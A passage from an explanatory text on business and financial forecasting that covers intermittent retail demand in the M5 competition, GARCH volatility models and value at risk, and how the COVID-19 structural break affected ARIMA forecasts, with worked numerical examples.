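| 0 (the median) | 1.0 | 3.4 |
| 1 (the mean) | 1.2 | 2.4 |

Forecasting the median minimises the absolute error, and the median is zero for any product that sells on fewer than half of all days. A team judged on absolute errors could therefore do well by forecasting zero for every such product. For this reason the organisers chose squared errors, which are lowest when the forecast is the mean.

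A store manager who ordered stock using the zero forecast would never restock the product and would lose all its sales. The mean gives the correct expected total of 28 units over four weeks. Adding up the means for thousands of series also gives their expected total, whereas adding up zero forecasts gives zero.

The mean is also the wrong amount to stock, because the store has to allow for busy days. Suppose each unit short costs four times as much as each unit left over, and the store can restock every night. The best stock level is then the 80 per cent quantile, because 4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 0.8. For this product it is two units, since sales are at most one unit on 70 per cent of days and at most two on 90 per cent. If each leftover unit costs 1, the expected daily cost is 2.5 with two units in stock, 3.0 with one and 4.0 with none. A retailer therefore needs forecasts of the mean to plan totals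 and forecasts of quantiles to set stock levels.

### Croston's method

The standard method for intermittent demand is one that J. D. Croston published in 1972. It forecasts the size of a sale and the time between sales separately, using simple exponential smoothing for each, and divides the first by the second:

forecast per day = average size of a sale ÷ average number of days between sales

Suppose the current averages are 4 units per sale and 5 days between sales, so the forecast is 0.8 units a day. The next sale is 6 units and comes after 3 days. With a smoothing parameter of 0.1, the new averages are 4 + 0.1 × 2 = 4.2 units and 5 − 0.1 × 2 = 4.8 days, and the forecast rises to 0.875 units a day.

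Later researchers corrected two faults in the original method. Dividing by an estimate of the average interval makes the forecast too high on average, so the Syntetos–Boylan version multiplies the forecast by one minus half the smoothing parameter, which here gives 0.95 × 0.875 = 0.83. The original method also updates the forecast only when a sale occurs, so if a store stops selling the product, the forecast stays at 0.875 for ever. The Teunter–Syntetos–Babai version replaces the interval with the probability of a sale and updates it every day. After 30 days without a sale, the probability has fallen to about 4 per cent of its earlier value (0.9 to the power of 30).

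In M5, Croston's method had no advantage over ARIMA even for single products in single stores, where it scored 0.926 against ARIMA's 0.917 (lower is better). Neither of the method's two later versions did better than ARIMA there. For total sales, Croston's method did much worse than the seasonal naive forecast because it predicts the same sales for every day of the week.

### Small errors that add up

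For single products in single stores, bottom-up ARIMA and exponential smoothing were almost equally accurate, with scaled errors of 0.917 and 0.915. But when the organisers added up the same forecasts to get total sales, ARIMA's error was 0.829 and exponential smoothing's was 0.426.

The weekly pattern probably explains most of this gap. If 30,490 products like the one above each sold 0.3 units more on Saturdays than on an average day, a model that missed this effect would have a typical Saturday error of 1.58 per product instead of 1.55, which is hard to detect in one series. For the total, however, the missed effect would add up to 9,147 units. If the products' random errors were independent, they would largely cancel, and their sum would have a standard deviation of only 1.55 × √30,490 = 271 units.

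A search that selects a model for each series separately is therefore unlikely to include weekly terms, even though the summed forecasts badly need them. ARIMA's score for total sales was closer to that of Croston's method, which ignores the weekly pattern, than to that of the seasonal naive forecast.

The top-down version fitted one ARIMA model to total sales, where the weekly pattern is obvious, and divided the forecast among the products in fixed shares, so every product's forecast had that pattern. It beat 30,490 separate ARIMA models at all 12 levels of aggregation, including single products in single stores.

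ARIMA held up best on total sales, the top level of the hierarchy. Adding the two outside variables lowered the top-down model's error at this level by 39 per cent, from 0.615 to 0.374. Of the 24 benchmarks, only exponential smoothing with the same variables did better. However, all of the top 50 teams beat ARIMAX on total sales, and the winner's error was about half as large.

Scores for the total come from a single series over 28 days, so luck plays a part. The team with the lowest error on the total finished 28th overall. For single products, the winner was only about 3 per cent more accurate than ARIMA, because most of the variation is random. If the example product's sales are independent from day to day, even a forecaster who knows the exact probabilities will have an RMSSE of about 0.71.

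### Local and global models

ARIMA is a local method, so it fits a separate model to each series. All of the top 50 teams in M5 used global models, which learn one set of rules from many series. Most of those teams that described their methods used LightGBM, a program for gradient-boosted trees.

A decision tree divides the data with a sequence of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the day is a Saturday or whether the price is at least 10 per cent below its usual level. Its forecast is the average for the group a case ends up in. Boosting builds hundreds of small trees one after another, each correcting part of the error left by the earlier ones. To forecast this way, an analyst makes a table with one row for each combination of product, store and day, and columns for recent sales, prices, calendar information, and product and store labels.

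A global model can learn effects that are too small to detect in one series. Suppose the example product has been on promotion for only 14 days, and the promotion raises average sales from 1 to 1.5 units a day. The standard error of average sales over those days is 1.55 ÷ √14 = 0.41, so an effect of 0.5 could easily be chance. With 1,000 similar products there are 14,000 promotion days, and the standard error falls to 0.013. The gain is smaller in practice, because sales of different products on the same day are correlated and promotions do not affect all products equally. But the trees can separate snacks from detergent, for example, if their responses differ in the data.

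A global model can also be simpler than a set of local models taken together. Fitting a separate ARIMA model with three coefficients to each product in each store would require 91,470 coefficients. *Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series* (2020) proves that local and global methods can produce the same forecasts for a set of series, even if the series are not similar. It also shows that the complexity of local methods grows with the number of series, while that of a global method stays constant. A forecaster can therefore make a global model much more complex than any single local model and still run less risk of fitting chance patterns.

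The winner, the South Korean undergraduate YeonJun Im, trained separate LightGBM models for each store, each category within a store and each department within a store. Im made two versions of each, one of which used its own earlier forecasts as past sales, for a total of 220 models. Im then forecast each series by averaging the forecasts of the six models that applied to it.

Im's models also used a loss function suited to zeros, based on the Tweedie distribution. This distribution has a lump of probability at zero and a long tail of positive values. For actual sales y and a forecast μ, which must be positive, the loss is

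y μ^(1−p) ÷ (p − 1) + μ^(2−p) ÷ (2 − p)

where p is a number between 1 and 2. On average, the loss is lowest when μ equals mean sales, so the forecasts aim at the mean, as the M5 score requires, and can never be negative.

### Making forecasts add up

A retailer needs forecasts for single products to order stock, for stores to plan staff, and for the whole firm to set budgets. If separate models produce these forecasts, the lower levels usually won't add up to the higher ones. Forecasts that add up exactly are called coherent. The M5 organizers ensured coherence by asking teams only for the 30,490 product-store forecasts and adding them up to get the rest.

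Suppose the forecasts for two stores are 10 and 20 units, while a separate model forecasts 36 for their total. The bottom-up method keeps the store forecasts and lowers the total to 30. The top-down method keeps the 36 and splits it between the stores according to their past shares of sales. If these were 40 and 60 per cent, the stores get 14.4 and 21.6.

A third approach, called reconciliation, adjusts all the forecasts by as little as possible. It chooses coherent values that minimise the sum of

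(adjusted forecast − original forecast)² ÷ error variance of the original forecast

If the three error variances are equal, the store forecasts become 12 and 22 and the total becomes 34. If the error variance is 1 for the forecast of the total and 4 for each store, the results are 12.7, 22.7 and 35.3. The total moves less because its forecast is more reliable. More advanced versions also allow for correlations between the errors.

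Many M5 teams tried reconciliation without success, probably because there were so many series. Matthias Anderer, who finished second, used a simpler adjustment, scaling LightGBM's product forecasts to bring them closer to a neural network's forecasts for the upper levels.

### Retail evidence from 2025 and 2026

Iyer and Dabbeeru compared LightGBM with reconciled exponential smoothing, which used only past sales, on nine data sets from four retailers. LightGBM had a lower overall error on seven of the nine, including earlier periods of the M5 data, where its error was 0.697 against 0.945 for exponential smoothing. Exponential smoothing was more accurate for soft drinks and snack crackers at Dominick's, a Chicago supermarket chain. They did not test ARIMA, but these results show that models based only on past sales can still be more accurate for some product groups.

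They also measured how much the models gained from information about prices, promotions and events. Removing it raised LightGBM's product-store error by 34 per cent for Dominick's soft drinks but by less than 1 per cent for Walmart, probably in part because Walmart relies on steady low prices instead of frequent promotions. Learning the effects of promotions therefore probably explains little of the gap between ARIMA and the M5 winner for single products, and shared calendar patterns probably explain more of the gap for totals. *Exploring the representativeness of the M5 competition data* (2021) found only small differences between Walmart's series and those of two other grocery retailers, in Ecuador and Greece, but the Dominick's result shows that the value of promotion data varies between chains.

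Global models can fail on products missing from their training data. When Iyer and Dabbeeru left a fifth of the Walmart products out of training, LightGBM's forecasts for them came to only 84 per cent of actual sales, even though the model's inputs included their recent sales. The cause was mostly the product label, which was uninformative for products outside the training data. Removing the label raised the forecasts for these products to 97 per cent of actual sales, but made forecasts for the products used in training slightly less accurate.

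*Comparative Analysis of Modern Machine Learning Models for Retail Sales Forecasting* (Hobor, Brčić and colleagues, 2025) uses 46,841 sales series for hygiene products from a retailer in southeastern Europe. The series had no sales on about two-thirds of days. Over 26 weeks, the typical error for a week's sales was 4.8 units for boosted trees trained on each product group, compared with 26.0 for exponential smoothing and 35.0 for a version of Croston's method.

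This comparison exaggerates the advantage of trees. They forecast one day at a time, each time using actual sales up to the day before, which a retailer planning 26 weeks ahead does not have. The statistical benchmarks were also weak, since forecasting the historical mean gave an error of 12.0.

Boosted trees do less well when they have little outside information to learn from. In *Are Gradient Boosting Models Suitable for Intermittent Demand Forecasting?*, Kislinskii and Hameed (2026) forecast monthly demand for 5,000 Royal Air Force spare parts, using only past demand and the calendar. They compared CatBoost, another boosted-tree program, with IMAPA, a method that smooths demand over periods of several lengths to reduce the number of zeros. For forecasts three months ahead, CatBoost had a slightly lower average absolute error, 2.32 against 2.40, but a much higher RMSSE, 0.71 against 0.46.

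The best results came from using CatBoost to predict whether there would be any demand and IMAPA to predict how much. Compared with IMAPA alone, this reduced absolute error by 19 to 25 per cent, depending on the horizon, but RMSSE by only 1 to 10 per cent. Part of the larger improvement may come from forecasting zero more often, which can lower absolute error even when it would leave a store without stock.

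## Exchange rates and IBM shares: forecasting volatility with GARCH

Most prediction intervals in the earlier cases assume that the errors have the same variance in every period. The airline model, for example, uses a standard deviation of 3.7 per cent for every month. Financial prices break this assumption because large changes cluster in some weeks and small changes in others. Bollerslev notes in *A Conditionally Heteroskedastic Time Series Model for Speculative Prices* that the changes themselves tend to be uncorrelated, but the clustering makes the size of tomorrow's change partly predictable even when its direction is not.

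An interval that ignores this pattern can look reliable on average but be too narrow on turbulent days. Suppose the error variance is 0.5 on half of all days and 1.5 on the other half. The overall variance is 1, so an ARIMA model with normal errors gives a 95 per cent interval of ±1.96. This interval contains 94 per cent of outcomes overall, but it misses 0.6 per cent of outcomes on calm days and 11 per cent on turbulent ones. The misses therefore cluster in turbulent periods, when they do the most harm to a bank or an importer.

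### ARCH and GARCH

The economist Robert Engle proposed a model for changing variance, which he called ARCH, for autoregressive conditional heteroskedasticity. "Heteroskedasticity" means that the variance changes, and "conditional" means that it depends on the recent past. The model has two equations:

e(t) = σ(t) z(t)

σ²(t) = ω + α1 e(t−1)² + … + αq e(t−q)²

Here e(t) is the error of an ARIMA model or a regression, σ²(t) is its variance given the past, and z(t) is independent noise with mean zero and variance 1. A large error in either direction raises the variance of the next q errors. The errors are still white noise because their signs are unpredictable, but their squares are correlated.

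*Autoregressive Conditional Heteroscedasticity with Estimates of the Variance of United Kingdom Inflation* (Engle, 1982) applied the model to British inflation. The ARCH effect was statistically significant, and the estimated variance rose substantially in the 1970s. *Modelling UK inflation uncertainty*, a Bank of England paper, explains that ARCH is useful to economists because it measures uncertainty from past forecasting errors instead of from how much inflation itself varies. Inflation can vary a lot without being uncertain if people can forecast it.

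An ARCH model needs many coefficients if turbulence lasts a long time. Bollerslev (1986), in *Generalized autoregressive conditional heteroskedasticity*, solved this problem by adding past variances to the equation. The most common version, GARCH(1,1), uses one squared error and one past variance:

σ²(t) = ω + α e(t−1)² + β σ²(t−1)

The variance stays positive if ω is above zero and neither α nor β is negative. If α + β is below 1, the variance returns to a long-run level of ω ÷ (1 − α − β).

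Take ω = 0.05, α = 0.10 and β = 0.85. The long-run variance is 0.05 ÷ 0.05 = 1. If the current variance is 1 and an error of 4 occurs, the next variance is

0.05 + 0.10 × 16 + 0.85 × 1 = 2.5

This is 1.5 above the long-run level. Because α + β is 0.95, the expected excess then shrinks by 5 per cent per period. Half of it is gone after about 14 periods. If errors stay close to zero for a long time, the variance falls towards 0.05 ÷ 0.15 = 0.33.

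GARCH applies the ARMA idea to squared errors. If u(t) is the difference between e(t)² and its forecast σ²(t), the equation becomes

e(t)² = ω + (α + β) e(t−1)² + u(t) − β u(t−1)

This is an ARMA(1,1) with an autoregressive coefficient of 0.95 and a moving-average coefficient of −0.85. If ω is zero and α + β equals 1, the variance forecast is simple exponential smoothing of past squared errors, and it never returns to a fixed level.

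### Testing for ARCH effects and fitting both equations

An analyst usually first fits an ARIMA model to the level of the series and then checks the squared residuals. In Engle's test, the analyst regresses each squared residual on the previous q squared residuals and multiplies the R² of this regression (the share of variation it explains) by the number of observations. If the variance is constant, the result approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with q degrees of freedom. With one lag, a value above 3.84 indicates ARCH effects at the 5 per cent level.

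Least squares still gives usable estimates of the ARIMA or regression coefficients when the variance changes. Engle showed that maximum likelihood is more efficient, in some cases by an unlimited factor. With normal errors, the software chooses the coefficients of both equations together to minimise

the sum over all periods of [log σ²(t) + e(t)² ÷ σ²(t)]

This is the same likelihood as in the Company X case, with the changing variance σ²(t) in place of the Kalman filter's F(t). An error of 4 adds 16 to the sum if the model forecast a variance of 1, but only 7.3 if it forecast 2.5. The logarithm stops the model from forecasting high variances all the time. Dividing by σ²(t) also means that observations from turbulent periods count less when the software estimates the ARIMA coefficients.

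Afterwards, the analyst divides each residual by its estimated standard deviation and checks that neither the results nor their squares are autocorrelated. If the squares are autocorrelated, the variance equation does not capture all of the volatility clustering.

The AR(1) from the background section shows how the two equations work together. Its coefficient is 0.7, its errors have a standard deviation of 5, and the last value is 110. Suppose the errors follow the example GARCH model, rescaled to a long-run variance of 25, and the latest error was four standard deviations in size. The table compares approximate 95 per cent intervals.

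| Periods ahead | Forecast | Interval, constant variance | Interval, GARCH |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 107.0 | ± 9.8 | ± 15.5 |
| 2 | 104.9 | ± 12.0 | ± 18.7 |
| 10 | 100.3 | ± 13.7 | ± 19.4 |
| 50 | 100.0 | ± 13.7 | ± 14.6 |

Both models give the same forecasts. The GARCH intervals are 58 per cent wider one period ahead, and most of the difference disappears after 50 periods.

### Value at risk

Banks use variance forecasts to calculate value at risk, the loss that a position should exceed on only a small share of days, such as 1 per cent. *Risk forecasting using Long Short-Term Memory Mixture Density Networks* (2025) gives the formula for a GARCH model as the forecast standard deviation multiplied by the relevant quantile of the error distribution and by the value of the position.

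Suppose the GARCH example describes daily returns (percentage price changes) with an average of zero. After the error of 4, the standard deviation is √2.5 = 1.58 per cent. The 1 per cent quantile of a normal distribution is 2.33 standard deviations below the mean, so the value at risk is 3.7 per cent, or $36,800 on a position of $1 million. With the long-run variance of 1, the value at risk would be $23,300.

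A common shortcut for the ten-day value at risk is to multiply the one-day figure by √10, which gives about $116,000 but assumes that the variance stays at 2.5. The daily variance forecasts decline towards 1 and add up to 22.0 over the ten days, which gives a value at risk of about $109,000. After a calm day the shortcut understates the risk, because the variance is then likely to rise.

The result also depends on the distribution of z(t). Even with normal z(t), a GARCH model produces more extreme returns than a constant-variance model, but often fewer than real markets do. Bollerslev therefore replaced the normal distribution with Student's t, which has fatter tails. With five degrees of freedom, the 95 per cent interval hardly changes, from ±3.10 to ±3.15. But the 1 per cent value at risk rises from $36,800 to $41,200, so a model can have good 95 per cent intervals and still understate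 rare losses.

### Why GARCH forecasts looked poor

By the 1990s, many studies had found strong GARCH effects in past data, but the models' forecasts seemed almost worthless. When researchers compared each variance forecast with the squared return that followed, the R² was usually below 0.10. *Answering the Skeptics* (Andersen and Bollerslev, 1998) cites an R² of 0.039 for weekly returns on the S&P 100 share index and 0.024 for seven years of daily returns on the mark–dollar exchange rate.

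Andersen and Bollerslev argued that the fault lay in the measure of success. Nobody can observe the variance of a single day, and the squared return is a very noisy substitute for it. If the true variance is exactly 1 and returns are normal, the squared return is below 0.02 on one day in ten and above 2.7 on another one in ten. Even a perfect variance forecast can't predict these differences. For a GARCH(1,1) that is exactly right, they derived the R² that a researcher should expect:

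R² = α² ÷ (1 − β² − 2αβ)

With α = 0.10 and β = 0.85, this is only 0.09. With normal errors it can never exceed one-third, whatever the coefficients.

GARCH(1,1) models fitted to daily exchange rates from October 1987 to September 1992 gave an α of 0.068 and a β of 0.898 for the mark against the dollar, so half of any excess variance disappeared in about 20 days. For the yen, the estimates were 0.104 and 0.844, which gives about 13 days. Ljung–Box tests on the standardised squared residuals detected no remaining clustering in either series.

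Andersen and Bollerslev then forecast the next 260 trading days with the coefficients fixed. They measured each day's variance both by its single squared return and by the sum of squared returns over shorter intervals, which forecasters call the realised variance. A day has 288 five-minute returns, and much of the noise in their squares cancels out in the sum.

| Returns used to measure variance | Mark: R² if the model is right | Mark: actual R² | Yen: actual R² |
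|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 0.063 | 0.047 | 0.025 |
| Eight-hour | 0.151 | 0.133 | 0.095 |
| Hourly | 0.383 | 0.331 | 0.237 |
| Five-minute | 0.483 | 0.479 | 0.392 |

Every row uses the same forecasts. With a better measure of actual volatility, the R² for the mark rises tenfold and almost equals the value expected from a correct model. The R² for the yen is lower, but it rises to 0.456 without the two most volatile days.

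This answers the claim that GARCH forecasts contain little information. It doesn't show that their level is right, because doubling every forecast would leave R² unchanged. Andersen and Bollerslev noted that their models overestimated volatility on ordinary trading days because the models didn't allow separately for the larger price changes after weekends and holidays.

### Does anything beat a GARCH(1,1)?

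By then, researchers had proposed dozens of extensions to GARCH. In *A Comparison of Volatility Models*, Hansen and Lunde (2001) asked whether any of them forecast better than basic GARCH. In their 2005 article, they compared 330 models on the mark–dollar rate and IBM shares. The models combined different variance equations with normal or t-distributed errors and several treatments of the average return. Hansen and Lunde estimated each model once, forecast the next day's variance each day for about a year, and compared the forecasts with realised variance using six measures of error.

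With so many models, some will beat GARCH(1,1) by luck. If all 329 alternatives were exactly as good as GARCH(1,1), about 16 would still appear significantly better in separate tests at the 5 per cent level. Hansen and Lunde therefore tested the whole set at once, with the null hypothesis that no alternative has a lower expected error than GARCH(1,1). To estimate how large a lead could arise by chance, they resampled the daily differences in error many times and recorded the largest lead in each resample.

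They used two versions of this test. The older version, the reality check, compares the raw leads and treats even very poor models as if they might equal the benchmark. Adding erratic, inaccurate models therefore makes a large lead seem more likely to arise by chance, which makes good models harder to detect. Hansen's test for superior predictive ability divides each lead by its standard error and reduces the influence of clearly poor models. In the 2005 comparison, the reality check had too little power to separate good models from bad ones.

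For the exchange rate, Hansen and Lunde found no evidence that any model beat GARCH(1,1). For IBM shares, GARCH(1,1) was clearly worse than models in which price falls and rises affect volatility differently.

Share prices often become more volatile after a fall than after an equally large rise. One explanation is leverage. When a firm's share price falls, its debt becomes larger relative to the value of its shares, which makes the shares riskier. Exchange rates have less reason to behave this way, because a fall in the mark against the dollar is also a rise in the dollar against the mark.

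GARCH(1,1) squares the error, so it ignores the sign. The GJR model, named after the economists Glosten, Jagannathan and Runkle, adds a term that applies only after a fall:

σ²(t) = ω + α e(t−1)² + γ I(t−1) e(t−1)² + β σ²(t−1)

Here I(t−1) is 1 if the last error was negative and 0 otherwise. Suppose ω is 0.05 and β is 0.85 as before, but α is 0.03 and γ is 0.14. Starting from a variance of 1, a fall of 4 raises the next variance to 3.62, while a rise of 4 raises it only to 1.38. GARCH(1,1) forecasts 2.5 in both cases, so a value at risk based on its forecast would be too low after the fall and too high after the rise.

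Another asymmetric model, EGARCH, describes the logarithm of the variance:

log σ²(t) = ω + α (|z(t−1)| − average |z|) + θ z(t−1) + β log σ²(t−1)

A negative θ makes falls raise the variance more than rises do. The logarithm keeps the variance positive without any restrictions on the coefficients.

### How the measure of volatility changed the IBM result

The software tutorial *Replicating Hansen & Lunde (2005)* repeats the IBM test with different measures of the daily variance. It covers 254 trading days from June 1999 to May 2000 and evaluates the variance forecasts by their average squared error.

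| Measure of daily variance | Models with a lower error than GARCH(1,1), out of 329 | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Squared daily return | 257 | 0.80 |
| Five-minute returns | 187 | 0.07 |
| One-minute returns | 189 | 0.02 |

With squared daily returns, more than three-quarters of the alternatives had a lower error than GARCH(1,1), but the outcomes were so noisy that the test could not rule out luck. With one-minute returns, fewer models had a lower error, yet the test rejected GARCH(1,1) at the 5 per cent level. Noisy measurement had therefore hidden a real weakness here and GARCH's forecasting ability in the earlier studies.

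Three of the tutorial's eight measures reject GARCH(1,1), and four others have p-values between 0.05 and 0.08, so the evidence from squared errors alone is moderate. The tutorial also presents the failure to reject with five-minute data as Hansen and Lunde's main finding. That was their result for exchange rates, but their published conclusion for IBM was the opposite.

Failure to reject GARCH(1,1) for the exchange rate does not prove that it is the best model, because one year of data may be too short to reveal another model's small advantage. More complicated models of the mark–dollar rate had no demonstrated benefit, but a model of shares should at least allow for asymmetry.

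### Forecasting realised volatility directly

Andersen and Bollerslev used five-minute returns to judge forecasts, but forecasters can also use them to make forecasts. The heterogeneous autoregressive model, or HAR, regresses tomorrow's realised volatility on its averages over the last day, week and month:

forecast = b0 + b1 × last day + b2 × average of last 5 days + b3 × average of last 22 days

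HAR is an autoregressive model with 22 past values but only four coefficients. If b1, b2 and b3 are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, yesterday's volatility has a total weight of 0.47, each of the four days before it has 0.07, and each of the 17 days before those has 0.01. The model can be estimated with ordinary least squares, and *Predicting Realized Variance Out of Sample* (2025) uses it as the baseline for that reason and because it has been accurate in the past.

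When volatility jumps, HAR can respond faster than a GARCH model fitted to daily returns because it uses realised volatility, which is a more precise measure than a squared daily return. A single squared return is so noisy that GARCH gives it a small weight, such as 0.10, and therefore adjusts slowly.

Forecasters can treat volatility like any other series once it is measurable, and ordinary ARMA models also work well on realised volatility. Brini (2026), in *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models*, forecast the volatility of 50 assets, including IBM shares, with eight econometric models and nine pretrained neural networks. One day ahead, an ARMA model of log volatility performed within a few per cent of Log-HAR, the HAR model applied to logarithms.

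Brini's accuracy measure, called QLIKE, penalises a variance forecast that is too low more than one that is too high:

QLIKE = actual ÷ forecast − log(actual ÷ forecast) − 1

Lower scores are better, and a forecast of half the actual variance scores 0.31, while one of twice the actual variance scores 0.19. The measure therefore suits risk managers, for whom underestimating risk is usually the more costly mistake.

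By this measure, six of the nine networks did not beat Log-HAR at any horizon. Only the smallest, Tiny Time Mixers, beat it one day, one week and one month ahead. Its loss one day ahead was 1.6 per cent lower than Log-HAR's, while the worst network's was 54 per cent higher. An equal average of Tiny Time Mixers and Log-HAR was as accurate as the best single model, which is consistent with the benefits of averaging seen in the forecasting competitions. Brini did not test GARCH, so we cannot tell from these results how many of the networks would beat it.

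### Neural networks against GARCH

*Prediction Inference for Hybrid Models on Realized Volatility Forecasting* (Parrella and Wu, 2026) compared GARCH with an LSTM, a neural network that keeps a memory of earlier values. In simulations with one or two years of daily data, the plain LSTM had a higher root mean squared error than GARCH(1,1) in five of eight settings, including all four with forecasts for a month instead of a week. Classical models also beat the plain LSTM in some tests on real share indices.

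They also tested hybrids, in which the LSTM receives the estimated coefficients of GARCH, EGARCH and exponential smoothing models as inputs. In the same simulations, the hybrid with an ARMA model for the average return had a lower error than GARCH(1,1) in five of the eight settings, while a hybrid with a simple moving average did so in only one. The simulated returns followed an ARMA process, so much of the better hybrid's advantage probably came from the ARMA part rather than the neural network.

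GARCH's 95 per cent intervals for volatility over the next week or month contained only 88 to 94 per cent of the simulated outcomes. The intervals assumed normal errors, but the simulated errors had fatter tails. For the hybrids, drawing future errors from past residuals instead of a normal distribution raised coverage in every setting. Part of the remaining shortfall probably comes from estimating the model on so little data.

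Some comparisons favour neural networks more strongly. In *Assessing Uncertainty in Stock Returns* (2025), networks that forecast a mixture of distributions had lower losses than GARCH and three of its asymmetric variants, including in volatile periods. Such results can depend heavily on the benchmark. In *A machine learning approach to volatility forecasting* (2026), first published in 2023, the best neural network had a mean squared error 11.5 per cent lower than HAR's but only 1.7 per cent lower than Log-HAR's, so taking logarithms achieved most of the improvement without a network. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) describes the evidence on deep learning in finance as mixed, with well-specified linear models still competitive when the data are noisy.

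### GARCH in business forecasting

A firm that buys copper or owes money in a foreign currency has years of daily prices, so it can use GARCH much as a bank does. The model would help the firm decide how much of the risk to hedge this month, but it would be of little use in predicting whether the price will rise.

If the analyst takes logarithms of sales, GARCH can slightly change the point forecast, because the average then depends on the variance. Company X's errors had a standard deviation of about 17 per cent. If a GARCH model raised the variance to 2.5 times its usual level, the forecast of average sales one month ahead would rise by about 2 per cent. The 95 per cent interval would change far more, widening from 28 per cent below and 40 per cent above the central forecast to 41 per cent below and 69 per cent above. Safety stock based on the standard deviation would have to rise by more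 than half.

But monthly sales records are usually too short to show whether the variance clusters. In the example with weights of 0.10 and 0.85, the correlation between one squared error and the next is only 0.18, so a regression on one lag has an R² of about 0.03. With that R², Engle's test statistic reaches its critical value of 3.84 at about 120 observations, or ten years of monthly data. Company X had 64 values after differencing. Estimating α and β separately takes even more data, because many combinations of the two fit a short series almost equally well.

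Monthly data also show less volatility clustering. If excess variance shrinks by 5 per cent per trading day, only about a third remains after a month of 21 trading days. Even where daily demand has calm and turbulent weeks, much of the pattern disappears in monthly totals.

Daily sales provide enough observations to fit a GARCH model, but their variance often changes for reasons the firm already knows. Demand may be less predictable in December, during promotions or on Saturdays. GARCH would react only after the first large error, whereas a model with a separate variance for promotion days can widen the forecast interval in advance. If the errors grow with the level of sales, a logarithm or power transformation is better.

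A single unusual event can also distort GARCH forecasts. If a strike halves sales for one month, the model forecasts high volatility for months afterwards, even if sales return to normal as soon as the strike ends. Adding an indicator variable for the strike month avoids this. GARCH is more useful when large errors of unknown cause tend to follow one another, and a firm needs a long record to establish that they do.

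## Travel and retail demand in 2020: forecasting through the pandemic

In the spring of 2020, governments closed borders, shops and restaurants to slow the spread of COVID-19, and demand for many products and services changed within weeks. Forecasters call an abrupt, lasting change in how a series behaves a structural break, and an ARIMA model fitted to earlier data does not account for one. Forecasts for the first months of the pandemic were bound to fail, but the accuracy of later forecasts depended partly on how forecasters treated the new data.

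### Forecasts from pre-pandemic data

US air passenger numbers fell from 59.8 million in February 2020 to 2.6 million in April, according to *Impact of different control policies for COVID-19 outbreak* by Meng, Gong and colleagues. April is normally busier than February, so a seasonal ARIMA forecast made in 2019 would have been at least 23 times the actual April figure. No ordinary prediction interval allows for such a fall. It is more than 70 standard deviations of a two-month forecast, based on the 3.7 per cent error of the 1949–1960 airline model.

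In *Forecasting interrupted time series*, Hyndman and Rostami-Tabar (2024) forecast the monthly number of overseas visitors to Australia from data up to December 2019. Their ARIMA and exponential smoothing (ETS) models both predicted the usual seasonal pattern for 2020. Australia closed its borders in March, and only 2,250 visitors arrived in April.

Retail sales fell less than travel and recovered sooner. US retail sales fell 16.4 per cent from March to April, and clothing stores' sales fell 78 per cent (Wahba, 2020, *Retail sales plunge a record 16.4% in April*). Nigrini, in *Estimating the nationwide lost retail sales for March-July 2020 due to COVID-19*, compared US sales with forecasts based on 2014–2019 data. Total sales from March to July were $206 billion below forecast, but July's sales were above it. Supermarkets and online shops sold more than forecast throughout the period, and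 department stores sold less.

Forecasts of freight carrying consumer goods were first too high and then too low in 2020. *Econometric Analysis of Pandemic Disruption and Recovery Trajectory* (2024) fits a (0,1,1)(0,1,0)12 model to the logarithm of US intermodal rail freight (containers and trailers that also travel by road or sea) for 2012–2019. The model's MAPE on pre-pandemic data was 3.3 per cent one month ahead and 5.8 per cent twelve months ahead. In April 2020, actual freight was about 10 per cent below the forecast. By the end of the year it was nearly 30 per cent above, as households bought goods instead of travelling and eating out. Part of that gap arose because the model extended the decline of 2018–2019 through 2020. With a flat forecast, the estimated effect of the pandemic would have been smaller.

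### What one collapsed month does to later forecasts

Suppose a series normally stands at 100 every month and falls to 20 in April 2020, a drop of 1.61 in its logarithm. The airline model's shock weights lower the logarithm of the May forecast by 0.60 of that drop, which puts the forecast at 38. They lower the logarithm of the April 2021 forecast by 0.99 of the drop, which puts that forecast at 20.

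If demand returns to 100 in May and stays there, the model gives these forecasts one month ahead:

| Month | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | 38 | 100 |
| June 2020 | 68 | 100 |
| July 2020 | 86 | 100 |
| April 2021 | 53 | 100 |
| May 2021 | 146 | 100 |
| June 2021 | 116 | 100 |

The forecasts recover within a few months, but a large error returns a year later. The seasonal part of the model still contains 39 per cent of the fall, so the forecast for April 2021 is far too low. When demand in April is normal, the model attributes part of the forecast error to a rise in the level of demand and forecasts 146 for May.

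Refitting the model also changes its error variance. If the software estimates the variance from 131 errors at the end of 2020, this single month raises the standard deviation from 3.7 to about 17 per cent. The 95 per cent interval one month ahead widens from about 7 per cent either side of the forecast to between 29 per cent below and 40 per cent above it. That is much too wide for ordinary months and still too narrow to include a fall of 80 per cent.

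The coefficient estimates also change. A one-month collapse pulls θ towards −1, because the squared errors are smallest when the model carries little of the collapse into the next forecasts. A lasting fall pulls θ towards zero, where the forecasts follow the latest value immediately. Unmarked outliers can also lead to the choice of a wrong model, according to *User-defined outliers* in the documentation for JDemetra+, a program that many European statistical offices use.

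### Marking the shock: intervention analysis

The standard remedy is intervention analysis, which George Box and George Tiao published in 1975. It is a regression with ARIMA errors in which the outside variable describes the event:

y(t) = ω x(t) + n(t)

Here n(t) follows an ARIMA model, ω is the size of the effect, and x(t) gives its shape. Three shapes are common for a shock in month T:

- Additive outlier: x(t) is 1 in month T and 0 in all other months.
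- Level shift: x(t) is 0 before month T and 1 from then on.
- Temporary change: x(t) is 0 before month T and δ^(t−T) from then on, with δ between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.7, the usual setting for monthly data, the effect shrinks by 30 per cent a month.

For the series that fell from 100 to 20, the choice determines the forecasts made in April 2020:

| Treatment of April 2020 | Forecast for May 2020 | Forecast for April 2021 |
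|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 38 | 20 |
| Additive outlier | 100 | 100 |
| Temporary change, δ = 0.7 | 32 | 98 |
| Level shift | 20 | 20 |

In April 2020, forecasters could not use the data to choose among the three shapes. When the shock is the latest observation, each indicator is a row of zeros followed by a single 1, so all three models fit the past equally well and have the same AICc. They start to differ only in May, and even then one noisy month may not be enough to choose among them.

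The shape also depended on decisions that governments had not yet made. Meng and colleagues fitted intervention models to air traffic up to May 2020 and forecast the rest of the year under different assumptions about how long restrictions would last. They forecast that US passenger numbers would fall to zero if restrictions lasted until December. The model's forecasts went below zero, which a model in logarithms would have prevented. With six months of restrictions, traffic from October was forecast to be within 6 per cent of its 2019 level. US traffic had only partly recovered by December.

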